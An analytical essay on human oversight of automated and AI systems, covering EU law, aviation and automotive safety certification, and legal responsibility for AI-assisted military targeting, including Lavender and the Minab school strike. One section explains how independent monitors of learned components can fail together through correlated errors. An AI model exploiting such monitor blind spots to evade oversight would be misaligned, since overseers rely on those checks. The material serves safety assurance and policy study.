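Green also argues that oversight rules shift blame from the leaders who chose an algorithm to the front-line staff who use it. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) named this pattern after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a person with limited control over an automated system takes the blame for its failure, which protects the system and the people behind it.

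One of her two main cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Workers clearing a clogged pipe accidentally cut off the flow of cooling water, and the reactor shut itself down as designed. Then a relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The backup supply couldn't get in because someone had left its valves closed after a test two days earlier. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the tank holding the reactor core, and the readings suggested too much water. The operators therefore turned off the emergency pumps, and over a third of the core melted.

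Within two weeks the *Los Angeles Times* blamed human error in a front-page headline. The presidential commission that investigated the accident criticised the industry's management, but also wrote that the equipment was good enough that the accident would not have been a major one without human failures. Elish accepts that the operators made things worse, but objects that this account leaves out the designers of the control room and the managers who had known about the troublesome pipe for weeks and kept the reactor running. Like the triage doctor with a misleading record, the operators made a reasonable decision given what they could see.

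Elish expects the same to happen to people who supervise newer machines, such as the safety driver in the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. But two accidents and their press coverage cannot show how common the pattern is, and some cases do not fit it. After the Patriot shootdowns, the Defense Science Board put much of the blame on the degree of automation and on poor identification equipment, although the British minister mentioned the troops' inexperience. Experiments with mock jurors, described in the section on medicine, test more directly how people divide blame between an operator and a machine.

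## What existing oversight rules and safety standards demand

Green wanted agencies to show that human oversight works before they relied on it. The European Union's AI Act, which became law three years after his survey, requires less. Suppliers must build high-risk systems that people can oversee, and users must appoint capable overseers, but neither is explicitly required to measure how many errors those overseers catch. Engineers who certify aircraft and chemical plants have long quantified human reactions, but their methods are hard to apply to learned systems because they depend on software being specified in advance.

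### Oversight duties under the AI Act

The Act's oversight rules cover systems it classes as high-risk. Some are used for purposes the Act lists, such as recruitment, credit assessment and law enforcement. Others are part of products already covered by their own safety laws, such as lifts and medical devices.

Providers' duties are in Article 14. The current wording, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires them to design a high-risk system so that people can "effectively" oversee it while it is in use. A provider can build safeguards into the product, tell the deployer what measures to take, or do both. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

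- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves abnormally;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- ignore, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system at all;
- stop the system in a way that leaves it in a safe state.

A supplier of the triage model could address most of this list with a manual, a warning about over-reliance and an override button. Making doctors aware of automation bias is a weak safeguard, since there is evidence that the bias persists despite training and explicit instructions. But the word "effectively" could demand more, though no court has yet had to decide whether it does. A supplier whose own trials showed that doctors caught only a fifth of the model's errors would struggle to call that oversight effective.

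The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also monitor the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think that using the system as instructed creates a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend its use and tell the provider and the regulator. A hospital that makes one doctor check forty discharges a shift has arguably not given her the necessary support. However, the article leaves deployers free to organise their own staff and resources.

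### Two people for each match

A stricter rule applies to remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance, for example by comparing faces on a station's cameras with a database. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it.

The rule that two people must confirm each match reduces false matches but also rejects more true ones. Suppose each checker rejects 80% of false matches and wrongly rejects 5% of true ones. If they make their mistakes independently, two checkers let through 4% of the false matches instead of 20%, but they reject almost 10% of the true ones. The benefit is smaller if both look at the same blurred photograph, because they may make the same mistake. A recital quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya allows the two checkers to work for the same organisation, and one of them may be the person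 operating the system.

Police, border, migration and asylum authorities do not have to follow the two-person rule where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. A false match in these areas can lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry, so some of the people with the most to lose from an error may not have the rule's protection.

### Exclusions and dates

The Act does not cover AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever uses them. It therefore does not apply to the system that defends a port against drones, or to any other military weapon. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text from the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows that this exclusion applies only "where and in so far" as the use is military. A triage model sold to both army and civilian hospitals would still come under the Act for its civilian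 use.

Articles 14 and 26 do not apply directly to cars, aircraft or machinery. But when the European Commission writes technical rules for vehicles or aviation, it must take into account the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including those on oversight.

The duties for covered systems have not yet begun. They were due to start in August 2026 for listed uses and August 2027 for regulated products. The National Law Review reported that an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026, days before the earlier deadline. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

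Many older systems will still be exempt. The duties apply to a system already on the market only if its design changes significantly after the relevant date, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. The Act's list includes emergency patient triage, but a private hospital that bought its triage model in 2026 could keep using it under the old rules for years unless the supplier changed its design significantly. The courts may have to decide whether retraining a model on new patients counts as such a change.

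### When a recommendation counts as the decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent.

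The word "solely" leaves the loophole that Green described, a token human approval. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed it in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case after the German credit agency that calculates the probability that a person will repay a debt. A lender had refused OQ a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and the lender made the decision.

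The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the Court's finding that a low score led to refusal "in almost all cases". The Court reasoned that if only the lender's final step counted, companies could get around Article 22 by dividing the work between them. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* adds that the Court read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so people are protected without having to invoke it.

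Baum and Laux would still place the bank clerk in the loop, because the bank cannot refuse the loan without the clerk's contribution. The Court instead considered how much the score influenced the result. Under that approach, if a hospital discharged nearly every patient with a low risk score, the score might legally count as the decision. It is uncertain, though, whether a court would extend a ruling about loans to a doctor who had also examined the patient.

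How heavily a clerk relies on a score is an imperfect test of oversight. She may follow it in almost every case because she has checked it and found it right. Another clerk could avoid appearing reliant by overruling the score at random, which would only add mistakes.

The Digital Omnibus on AI left Article 22 unchanged. In November 2025, the Commission separately proposed rewriting it as a list of cases in which fully automated decisions are allowed. The SCHUFA interpretation stands unless Parliament and the member states adopt that change. Britain has already replaced its version through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which allows more automated decisions, subject to safeguards. The Act treats a decision as solely automated if no person was meaningfully involved, so a person's signature alone should not count as meaningful involvement.

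### How engineers certify ordinary software

Safety engineers start with a hazard analysis, which lists what could go wrong, how bad it would be and what could cause it. They then write requirements that would prevent each hazard or make it rare enough, and trace every requirement to a part of the design, the code that implements it and a test. An inspector can follow these links in either direction, and every piece of code should serve a requirement.

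The permitted failure rate depends on the severity of the harm. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, has four safety integrity levels. At the strictest level, a system that works continuously may fail dangerously less than once in 100 million hours. Civil aviation goes further for failures that would normally destroy the aircraft, which must occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Regulators derived this figure from an accident rate of roughly one per million hours. They attributed a tenth of those accidents to aircraft systems and assumed that about 100 different failures could each cause one:

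(1/1,000,000 × 1/10) ÷ 100 = 1/1,000,000,000.

Aviation standards set software assurance levels from A to E, and the worse the possible outcome of a failure, the more checking the developer must do. The standards do not assign software a failure rate, because its failures come from design mistakes. Engineers can estimate failure rates for a pump or a circuit from how often its parts wear out, but software doesn't wear out.

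Safety calculations can also count people as safeguards. Suppose that pressure in a chemical reactor rises dangerously once every ten years, and that the company will accept an explosion only once every 100,000 years. The safeguards must reduce the risk by a factor of 10,000. A relief valve reduces it by a factor of ten. Process engineers conventionally count an operator who responds to an alarm as another factor of ten, provided the alarm is clear and there is enough time to act, often at least ten minutes. The automatic shutdown must then supply the remaining factor of 100, so it may fail at most once in every 100 times it is needed. Without the operator, the limit would be once in 1,000.

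If d is the share of errors a supervisor corrects, the operator reduces the risk by a factor of 1/(1 − d). The company's factor of ten is therefore correct only if the operator catches 90% of emergencies. If the operator catches only half, the factor is two, and explosions will be five times as frequent as the company calculated.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing made an assumption of this kind about pilots. The 737 MAX had a program called MCAS, which lowered the nose when a sensor indicated that the wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle. MCAS followed programmed rules and did not use machine learning. It relied on only one of the aircraft's two such sensors, so a single faulty reading could make it push the nose down repeatedly.

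Boeing classed an unwanted activation of MCAS, the 737 MAX's automatic flight-control software, in normal flight as "major" rather than "catastrophic", because it expected pilots to recognise and correct the problem within about four seconds. Aviation guidance allows a major failure about once in 100,000 flight hours, which is 10,000 times as often as a catastrophic one. Designs must also not allow a single fault to cause a catastrophe, but that rule does not protect against a failure that the manufacturer has classed as major. The assumption about pilots therefore helped to justify relying on one sensor.

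The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air accidents, reported in 2019 that Boeing had tested pilots' responses to the nose-down movement caused by MCAS, an automated flight-control system, without simulating the broken sensor that would trigger it. In a real failure, that sensor also set off a stall warning and alerts about airspeed and altitude. A congressional investigation later found that a Boeing test pilot had needed more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012 and had called the result catastrophic. Airline pilots' manuals did not explain MCAS.

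On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air crew countered MCAS more than twenty times before their aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing 189 people. The previous day, another crew had landed the same aircraft safely after the same fault, with help from a third pilot in the cockpit. In March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines crew switched off the electric motor that MCAS was using, but at high speed they could not turn the manual wheel meant to replace it. Their aircraft crashed, killing 157 people.

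Some crews could recover, but not reliably enough to justify Boeing's reliance on them as a safeguard. The revised MCAS compares both sensors and activates only once each time the angle becomes too steep. Pilots now train for its failure in a simulator.

### What a learned component breaks

Investigators could at least read and correct the 737 MAX's rules. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) wrote in a 2024 concept paper that existing assurance methods are not suited to learning processes. A learned component causes difficulties at every step of assurance.

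| Step | With specified software | With a learned component |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard analysis | Engineers ask what happens if each function fails | Harm can occur without a fault, because the model misjudges an unusual input |
| Requirements | Developers write down the behaviour before they code it | Nobody can fully specify "recognise a pedestrian", so the training data does part of the job |
| Traceability | Each piece of code serves a stated requirement | No particular number in the model corresponds to a requirement |
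| Failure rate | Careful development gives grounds for expecting few mistakes | Testers can measure an error rate, but it may change with the weather or the patients |
| Human response | An alarm tells the operator to act | The wrong output may look like any other, so no alarm sounds |
| Changes | Engineers retest the parts that a change affects | Retraining can alter behaviour anywhere |

Standard code tests are also much less useful for neural networks. Aviation developers working at the highest safety level must test every decision in the program. But a neural network runs almost the same calculations for every image, so testing it on a few images can exercise all the code and reveal very little about what the network will get wrong.

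### Three billion hours

It might seem simpler to ignore how the model works and just test it for long enough. Suppose that failures occur at random, at an average rate of p per hour. The chance of seeing none in T hours is

e^(−pT).

A system that fails at a rate of p per hour or worse has at most an e^(−3), or about 5%, chance of running for 3/p hours without a failure. This is what engineers mean when they claim, after that many failure-free hours, 95% confidence that the true rate is below p.

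For a target of one failure in a billion hours, the test takes three billion hours. A thousand aircraft flying ten hours a day would need more than 800 years to complete it. One failure during the test would raise the total to about 4.7 billion hours. The result would apply only to the version tested, in conditions like those of the test, so a retrained model would need a full new test. Simulation is faster, but it helps only if it reproduces the rare events that cause failures, including those nobody has thought of.

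By the same calculation, a more modest target takes far fewer cases to verify. About 300 cases without a mistake would show that a triage model is wrong in fewer than 1% of cases. But showing that it misses fewer than 1% of torn aortas would take about 300 patients with torn aortas, none of them missed, and five years of the hospital's records might contain only a handful.

### What engineers use instead

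One alternative is to limit where the system operates, as the planner did when she confined the port's defences to a closed area. A smaller set of conditions is easier to cover in training data and testing. The system or its supervisor must still detect when those conditions no longer hold.

Engineers can also add a separate monitor that checks the learned component and hands control to a simpler system when it detects a problem. An aircraft that taxis by camera, for example, might have conventional software that compares its position with a map of the taxiway and triggers the brakes to stop the aircraft if something is wrong. This fallback is harder to use in the air, where the aircraft must keep flying while a pilot or another system takes over.

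A monitor can make testing feasible. Suppose a learned system misidentifies the runway on one landing in 1,000, and its monitor misses one such mistake in 1,000. If the two fail independently, an undetected error occurs only once in a million landings. Testing the pair together to that standard would take three million landings, but testing each part to its own one-in-1,000 standard takes only about 3,000 trials without a failure.

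Everything depends on the word "independently". Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, sets out the mathematics for software security, building on work from the 1980s. Let b be the chance that one component makes an error in a given situation, and t the chance that its checker misses it. Averaged over all situations, the chance that an error gets past both is

(average of b) × (average of t) + covariance of b and t.

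The covariance is positive when the situations that make one component likely to fail also tend to make the other likely to fail. In the runway example, suppose both components fail only in fog, which affects 1% of landings, and each fails in 10% of foggy landings. Averaged over all landings, each still fails once in 1,000. But errors get past both once in 10,000 landings (0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1), a hundred times as often as we would expect from multiplying the two average failure rates.

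Testing the two parts in ordinary weather would not reveal this. Ghanem proposes comparing how often a checker misses the other component's own errors with how often it misses errors that testers planted independently. He also argues that buying the checker from a different company does not guarantee independence, because both companies may have trained on the same public data. A monitor that works on a different principle, such as one that uses a map instead of a camera, is more likely to be independent. A person who reads the machine's answer before forming her own view is not fully independent of it either.

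Developers bring this evidence together in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It divides the main claim into smaller ones and gives evidence for each. A safety case can merely confirm what its authors already believe. In 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing 14 people. An official review found that the people involved in its safety case had missed the danger, partly because they assumed that an aircraft with such a long record was safe anyway.

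The car industry's ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, applies this approach to AI in road vehicles. It supplements ISO 26262, which covers malfunctions, and ISO 21448, which covers systems that work as designed but cannot cope with a situation. Developers set safety requirements for the AI component, manage its datasets throughout their life cycle, argue that the remaining risk is acceptable and keep monitoring the vehicle in use. Developers themselves have to justify what error rate is acceptable. ISO/PAS 8800 is a publicly available specification, a provisional standard that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) can issue before there is enough agreement for a full one.

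### Aviation's levels of AI

EASA has gone further than most regulators in adapting its methods to learned systems. It classifies them by how authority is divided between the system and the user. EASA (2026) added a Level 0 in a paper for a conference of aviation authorities.

| Level | What the system does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Collects and analyses information unconnected with any decision | Does not interact with it directly |
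| 1 | Supplies information or suggests a decision | Decides, and carries out every action |
| 2 | Can choose and carry out actions | Directs and watches it, and can override it at any time |
| 3A | Decides and acts with full authority | Monitors it remotely |
| 3B | Decides and acts with full authority | Takes no part |

EASA considers both the level and the consequences of failure when deciding whether to approve a system. Under the 2024 concept paper, it will at first accept no learned component that needs assurance level A or B, the levels for the most dangerous failures. For models trained on examples without labels, it will accept only level D. Developers also may not lower the assurance level of parts within a learned component, although they sometimes can in ordinary designs when other parts provide a backup. These limits largely avoid the problem of the three billion hours by keeping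 learned software out of the functions that would need them.

For less critical uses, EASA proposes "learning assurance", which moves much of the scrutiny from code to data. Developers define the conditions in which the system will operate, show that their data represents those conditions and keep the test data separate from the training data. They must then show that the model works on cases that were not in its training data and on disturbed inputs.

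In November 2025 EASA published NPA 2025-07, its first formal proposal for rules on AI. EASA describes it as detailed specifications that respond to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence AI Consultation* (2025) called it the first part of a two-stage process. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA said the second proposal will connect the general specifications to existing aviation rules. EASA also said that certified systems may not keep learning in operation. Developers must retrain them offline and introduce each new version through a controlled change.

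The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that people must remain the sole decision-makers and warned against giving AI even limited operational authority. This position would rule out much of Level 2. EASA is less strict, but it accepts in its conference paper that placing a human in the loop is not enough. It suggests that authorities ask applicants whether the role they expect a person to play is realistic in both normal and abnormal conditions, which Boeing judged badly when it assessed MCAS.

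In June, EASA (2026) published a draft of the next concept paper, which extends the guidance to Level 3, where the person may be elsewhere or absent. Comments closed on 12 August. In 2024, EASA had said that Levels 1 and 2 do not change existing accountability arrangements because the person keeps full oversight, but that Level 3 would need separate consideration because the authority to decide passes to the system.

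## Who is responsible for an unlawful attack

EASA left open who should be responsible for an aircraft system once it has the authority to decide. For weapons, the law of war settles this in principle by placing the duties on people and states, whatever equipment they use. But when software supplied the target, it can be hard to show that a particular person broke those duties, and harder still to punish anyone.

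### What an attacker must do

Three of an attacker's main duties appear in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions.

- **Distinction:** attack only fighters and military objectives. An object is a military objective if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage at the time.
- **Proportionality:** do not attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage.
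- **Precautions:** take constant care to spare civilians, and do everything feasible to verify that the target is military.

The United States has not joined the Protocol, but Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* notes that these rules on military objectives and verification also count as customary law, which binds states without a treaty.

The Protocol places the duty to verify on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". Software can compare images or count vehicles for them, but it can't join a treaty, stand trial or pay compensation. An army that buys a target-recognition model therefore still has to verify its targets. The model is another source of information, and the army needs to know how reliable it is.

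How much checking is feasible depends on the time and equipment available. A soldier watching a truck speed towards a checkpoint can check less than a staff officer planning to bomb a building next month. If an army chose its own timetable, lack of time is a weak excuse for checking too little.

### Reviewing a weapon that changes

Article 36 of the Protocol requires states to review any new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Among other things, reviewers ask whether a user can aim the weapon at a specific military target. They can largely settle this for a rifle in one review, because rifles made next year will shoot the same way as those made this year.

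A learned system may change within a year. Suppose reviewers test a target-recognition model on 2,000 pictures of civilian vehicles, including 40 water tankers. It marks 20 of the vehicles as military, one of them a tanker. The supplier then retrains the model, and the new version marks only 12 vehicles as military, but 8 of them are tankers. The overall error rate has fallen from 1% to 0.6%, while the error rate for tankers has risen from 2.5% to 20%. The new version could be far more dangerous in a town that depends on tankers for drinking water.

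Article 36 does not specify when a modified weapon becomes a new one. Repeating the whole review after every update would be safest, but a supplier might release updates faster than lawyers could review them. A state could instead set limits in advance, including a maximum error rate for each kind of civilian vehicle, and review again any version that exceeds them. This would have caught the problem with the tankers, but only because someone had decided to count them separately.

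Some states may skip reviewing targeting software that only recommends targets, because they do not regard it as a weapon. That definition of a weapon seems too narrow when the software largely determines what the army attacks. Even a thorough review cannot check the intelligence that the army will load into the system years later.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) proposed restricting autonomous weapons to objectives that are military by nature, in a working paper for the UN talks on these weapons. Under this restriction, they could attack a tank but not a civilian van that an army had borrowed to carry shells.

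### The officer who approves

In a hypothetical war, drones watch a road behind enemy lines. A target-recognition model marks a white van as a military supply vehicle, and an officer approves a strike. The van was taking six farm workers home, and the strike kills all of them.

In tests, the model marked 95% of military vehicles and 2% of civilian ones. Only one vehicle in 100 on this road is military. Out of 10,000 vehicles, the model would correctly mark 95 of the 100 military ones and wrongly mark 198 of the 9,900 civilian ones, so only about a third of the marked vehicles would be military (95 ÷ 293). An officer who knows this has a strong reason to look for other evidence before approving a strike.

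The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), makes it a war crime to intentionally direct an attack against civilians. Article 30 generally requires intent and knowledge, and ICC judges in the *Bemba* and *Lubanga* cases held that awareness of a mere risk is not enough. Other authorities accept recklessness, which means knowingly taking an unjustified risk. Kumar (2026), in *Was the Attack on an Iranian Primary School a War Crime?*, quotes a 2003 judgment of the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, which held that someone who recklessly attacks civilians "acts willfully". She adds that experts disagree about this and that the American military generally takes "willfully" to mean deliberately.

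The officer's guilt therefore depends on both what he knew and which standard the court applies.

| What the officer knew | Under the ICC's standard | Where recklessness is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone in the van was a civilian | Guilty | Guilty |
| Two marks in three on this road were wrong, and he approved without looking at the video | Probably not guilty | Possibly guilty |
| Nothing about the error rate, because he had not read the test report | Not guilty | Probably not guilty, since he was only careless |
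| The video and a second source both supported the model | Not guilty | Not guilty |

The last row is the rule that an honest and reasonable mistake is not a crime. A tribunal applied it in 1948 to Lothar Rendulic, a German general who had devastated northern Norway because he expected a Soviet pursuit that never came. It acquitted him on that charge because he had honestly judged the destruction necessary on the information he had. Under Article 32 of the Rome Statute, a factual mistake is a defence if it means the accused lacked the required state of mind. Even an unreasonable mistake can therefore prevent a conviction at the ICC if the judges believe it was honest.

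The same kind of mistake happens without machine learning. In August 2021 an American drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul, seven of them children, after analysts followed a white Toyota for hours and mistook it for a car bomb. The air force's inspector general called it an honest mistake, and the Pentagon punished nobody.

Marta Bo, a researcher on international law, argues in *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* (Asser Institute, 2026) that a gross failure to verify a target can be evidence of intent, knowledge or recklessness, although a failure to take precautions is not itself a war crime. If the officer approved 200 marks in an hour with the video switched off, he would struggle to convince a court that he had believed each one was a legitimate target.

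This argument is most persuasive where recklessness is enough for a conviction. An officer who doesn't check the target has often accepted a risk to civilians, but he may still sincerely hope that the target is military, which is not the same as intending to hit civilians. Prosecution is harder if the model has a good record, because relying on it is more reasonable. Automation bias may explain why the officer did not check the target, but it does not show that he did enough to verify it.

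### The commander

Article 28 of the Rome Statute makes military commanders criminally responsible for some crimes by forces under their effective control. The commander must have known, or should have known in the circumstances, that her forces were committing or about to commit crimes. She must also have failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent the crimes or have them investigated, and the crimes must have resulted from her failure to control her forces properly. The Statute applies a stricter test to civilian superiors, who must have known of the crimes or consciously disregarded clear information about them. Just Security describes this test rather than the one for military commanders.

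Suppose the officer's commander reads weekly reports showing that her staff strike vans they know to be civilian. She does nothing, and her staff then strike the van with the farm workers. The commander could be convicted along with the officer. But if the officer made an honest mistake, command responsibility doesn't apply because there was no crime for the commander to prevent. She can't be held responsible for a crime by the model either, since software cannot commit one.

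The "should have known" standard allows a court to convict a commander who was careless about her subordinates' crimes, but it does not make their carelessness a crime. A prosecutor might do better to examine the commander's own decisions. If she ordered staff to approve every target the system marked, knowing that most were wrong, she took the risk herself, though the ICC would still require intent.

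### The developer

The model's developer is even harder to prosecute as an accomplice. Article 25 of the Rome Statute covers people who help with a crime, including by supplying the means, but requires that they do so "for the purpose of facilitating" it. An engineer who wanted to sell an accurate product did not have that purpose, even if she knew about the tankers. If the officer committed no crime, the engineer could not have assisted one either. The company could not be a defendant at the ICC, which tries only natural persons.

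The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia required only that accomplices knew they were assisting a crime and contributed substantially to it. Under that standard, an engineer might be guilty if she kept adjusting the model for a unit she knew was hunting civilians. A saboteur would be guilty under either standard. If she secretly trained the model to mark farm vehicles so that the army would kill the workers, the Rome Statute could treat her as committing the crime through the officer, even though he was innocent.

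### The state

State responsibility does not require a crime, so a claim against the officer's state can succeed in many cases where prosecuting him would fail. His approval counts as the state's act even if he disobeyed orders. If the army gave him no video and never told him the error rate, it failed to take feasible precautions, even though he did his best.

The result is less certain if everyone took reasonable care. On Just Security's reading, distinction is an objective duty, so an attack on a civilian object breaches it whatever the attacker believed. On the United States' view, an attacker who reasonably and in good faith believed the target was lawful does not breach the duty. The attack that killed the farm workers would be a breach on the first view but not on the second.

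A state that breaks the law of war owes full reparation, including compensation, as Kumar notes, but this can be hard to collect. The International Court of Justice, which hears disputes between states, can decide a case only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction. In 2012 it held that national courts must respect a foreign state's immunity for what its armed forces did during a war. States sometimes pay for political reasons. After American aircraft bombed China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999, reportedly because of an outdated map, the United States agreed to pay China $28 million for the building and $4.5 million for the dead and injured.

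### War torts

In *War Torts* (2016), the American law professor Rebecca Crootof proposed another way to compensate victims. She argued that criminal law punishes wilful wrongdoing, but an autonomous weapon may seriously violate the law of war without anyone acting wilfully. In such cases, she proposed, the state that used the weapon should be strictly liable, so victims' families would need to prove what happened but not what anyone was thinking. The 1972 treaty on space objects provides a precedent, since it makes a state pay for damage that its satellites cause on the ground, regardless of fault.

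This version might not cover the strike on the van, because an officer approved it. A rule limited to autonomous weapons could encourage armies to add a meaningless approval button to avoid liability. Crootof's 2022 article, also called *War Torts*, avoids this problem by extending liability to civilian harm from any weapon, whether or not the attack was lawful.

The broader proposal would give armies a financial reason to find out how often their models are wrong, but a rich state might treat the payments as a cost of war. Families would also need evidence from a battlefield that the attacker may control. Above all, the proposal would need states' agreement, and those that expect to do most of the bombing have the least reason to give it.

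### Lavender

In April 2024 the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call published an investigation based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. According to them, a machine-learning system called Lavender rated how likely people in Gaza were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. At one point it had marked about 37,000 people as suspected militants. The officers said the army approved its use after a sample check found it about 90% accurate. One said he had spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the target was a man.

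The sources also said that, early in the war, the army allowed strikes expected to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant. If so, people set that limit, and it would have applied even if the system had been perfectly accurate.

The Israeli army denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It said that analysts had to examine each target independently and that it did not carry out strikes when it expected excessive harm to civilians. Both sides therefore agree that Lavender existed and organised information about people, but they disagree about whether it rated them and how carefully anyone checked the results. No official inquiry has publicly settled either point.

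If the officers' account is accurate, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people may have been marked wrongly, although not everyone on the list was attacked. Confirming that a target is male provides almost no evidence that he is a fighter. Staff who knew the error rate and checked only that the target was male would resemble the officer in the table's second row, whose guilt depends on whether recklessness is enough.

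The ICC issued arrest warrants in November 2024 for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and its former defence minister, Yoav Gallant. *Education under attack during conflict* (Irish Centre for Human Rights, 2026) notes that the alleged crimes include intentionally directing attacks against Gaza's civilians. The court's public announcement did not mention AI.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran, a missile strike on the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The building had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard naval base. By 2016 a wall separated it from the base, and it had its own entrances and a painted sports field, all visible in satellite images. Video and missile fragments indicate that the weapons were Tomahawk cruise missiles, which only the United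 States was known to use in the war.

The United States also used AI extensively in the campaign. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) describes Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence from many sources and used Anthropic's Claude model to rank targets and draft legal justifications for strikes. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds on average. Many people worked at once and planners had chosen some targets long before, so this average is not the time spent reviewing each target. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US Central Command, confirmed that AI helped his staff process information but said humans made the final decisions. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* notes that no available reporting establishes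 that an AI system independently decided to attack the school.

Accounts of what went wrong come mainly from unnamed officials, who say that the Defense Intelligence Agency's records still listed the building as military and that Central Command took the building's coordinates from those records. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* relays a *Los Angeles Times* report that an analyst had noticed the changes to the site in 2019 and recorded them in a tool that was not connected to the official target database. It is unclear whether Central Command ran an optional accuracy check on its intelligence.

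The role of AI in the mistake is disputed. In March, Albergotti reported that former officials blamed the analysts who compiled the target list (*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, 2026). Bloomberg later described the findings of an unreleased Pentagon investigation. Officials told Bloomberg that some Central Command staff had relied too heavily on Maven, expecting it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence (Hindustan Times, *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*). They also blamed a shortened planning period and cuts to staff who work on protecting civilians. Palantir said that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in it, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

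Both accounts could be true. People may have left the wrong label in the database, and others may then have assumed that the software would catch it. If so, the software was supposed to check people's work, the reverse of the usual arrangement, but nobody had made sure that it did. Bo argues that failing to configure such a system to use recent data would itself breach the duty to take precautions.

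### Whether the mistake was a crime

Human Rights Watch (2026) argued that the strike violated the laws of war and was not a "blameless mistake", because the military had clearly failed to take all feasible precautions. That conclusion is convincing because the building could not move, the attackers chose when to start the war, and current images showed a school.

It is much less clear that anyone committed a war crime. In September a UN fact-finding mission on Iran found reasonable grounds to believe the United States had. The mission found that the United States had been aware of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object and had acted recklessly, Reuters reported in The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. It also said the attackers had relied on unverified intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was present, which the accounts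 of an outdated database do not explain.

According to Just Security, a targeting error based on an old database entry falls well short of the Rome Statute's standard if nobody in the targeting chain knew the building was a school. Recklessness also has to be a particular person's state of mind. The analyst apparently knew that the site had changed but did not approve the strike, and the officers who approved it may not have known. Their combined knowledge shows that the United States had the information it needed, which is relevant to state responsibility, but it does not make any of them guilty. The Pentagon's records might show that someone received a warning and ignored it.

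According to The Korea Times' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026), the mission based its findings on interviews with 73 people, images, video and information from organisations and experts. The findings are not binding, and the mission can't bring criminal cases. Its "reasonable grounds" standard is also much lower than the standard for a conviction. The ICC would face a jurisdictional obstacle because neither the United States nor Iran is a member.

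### Whether anyone has answered for an AI-related error

No court is publicly known to have convicted anyone, and no army to have disciplined anyone, for a targeting error that officials attributed to AI, though armies may have disciplined people in secret. In March the Pentagon opened an inquiry into the Minab strike under a general from outside the chain of command. *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, an October Bloomberg article in The Straits Times, cited officials as saying that the report had been almost complete for months, but the Pentagon planned to withhold it until after the elections at the earliest. Both houses of Congress were considering provisions to force its release. On 22 November, 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), a Russian news item relaying The Atlantic, reported that the causes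 of the strike were still not public.

Earlier cases without AI suggest that severe punishment for an unlawful attack is unlikely. In 2015, American forces repeatedly struck a Doctors Without Borders hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan. The US military found that some personnel had failed to comply with the law of armed conflict, but it imposed only minor discipline and said that the term "war crimes" was typically reserved for intentional acts. Israel dismissed two officers in April 2024 after its drones killed seven World Central Kitchen aid workers. The army did not attribute that mistake to AI.

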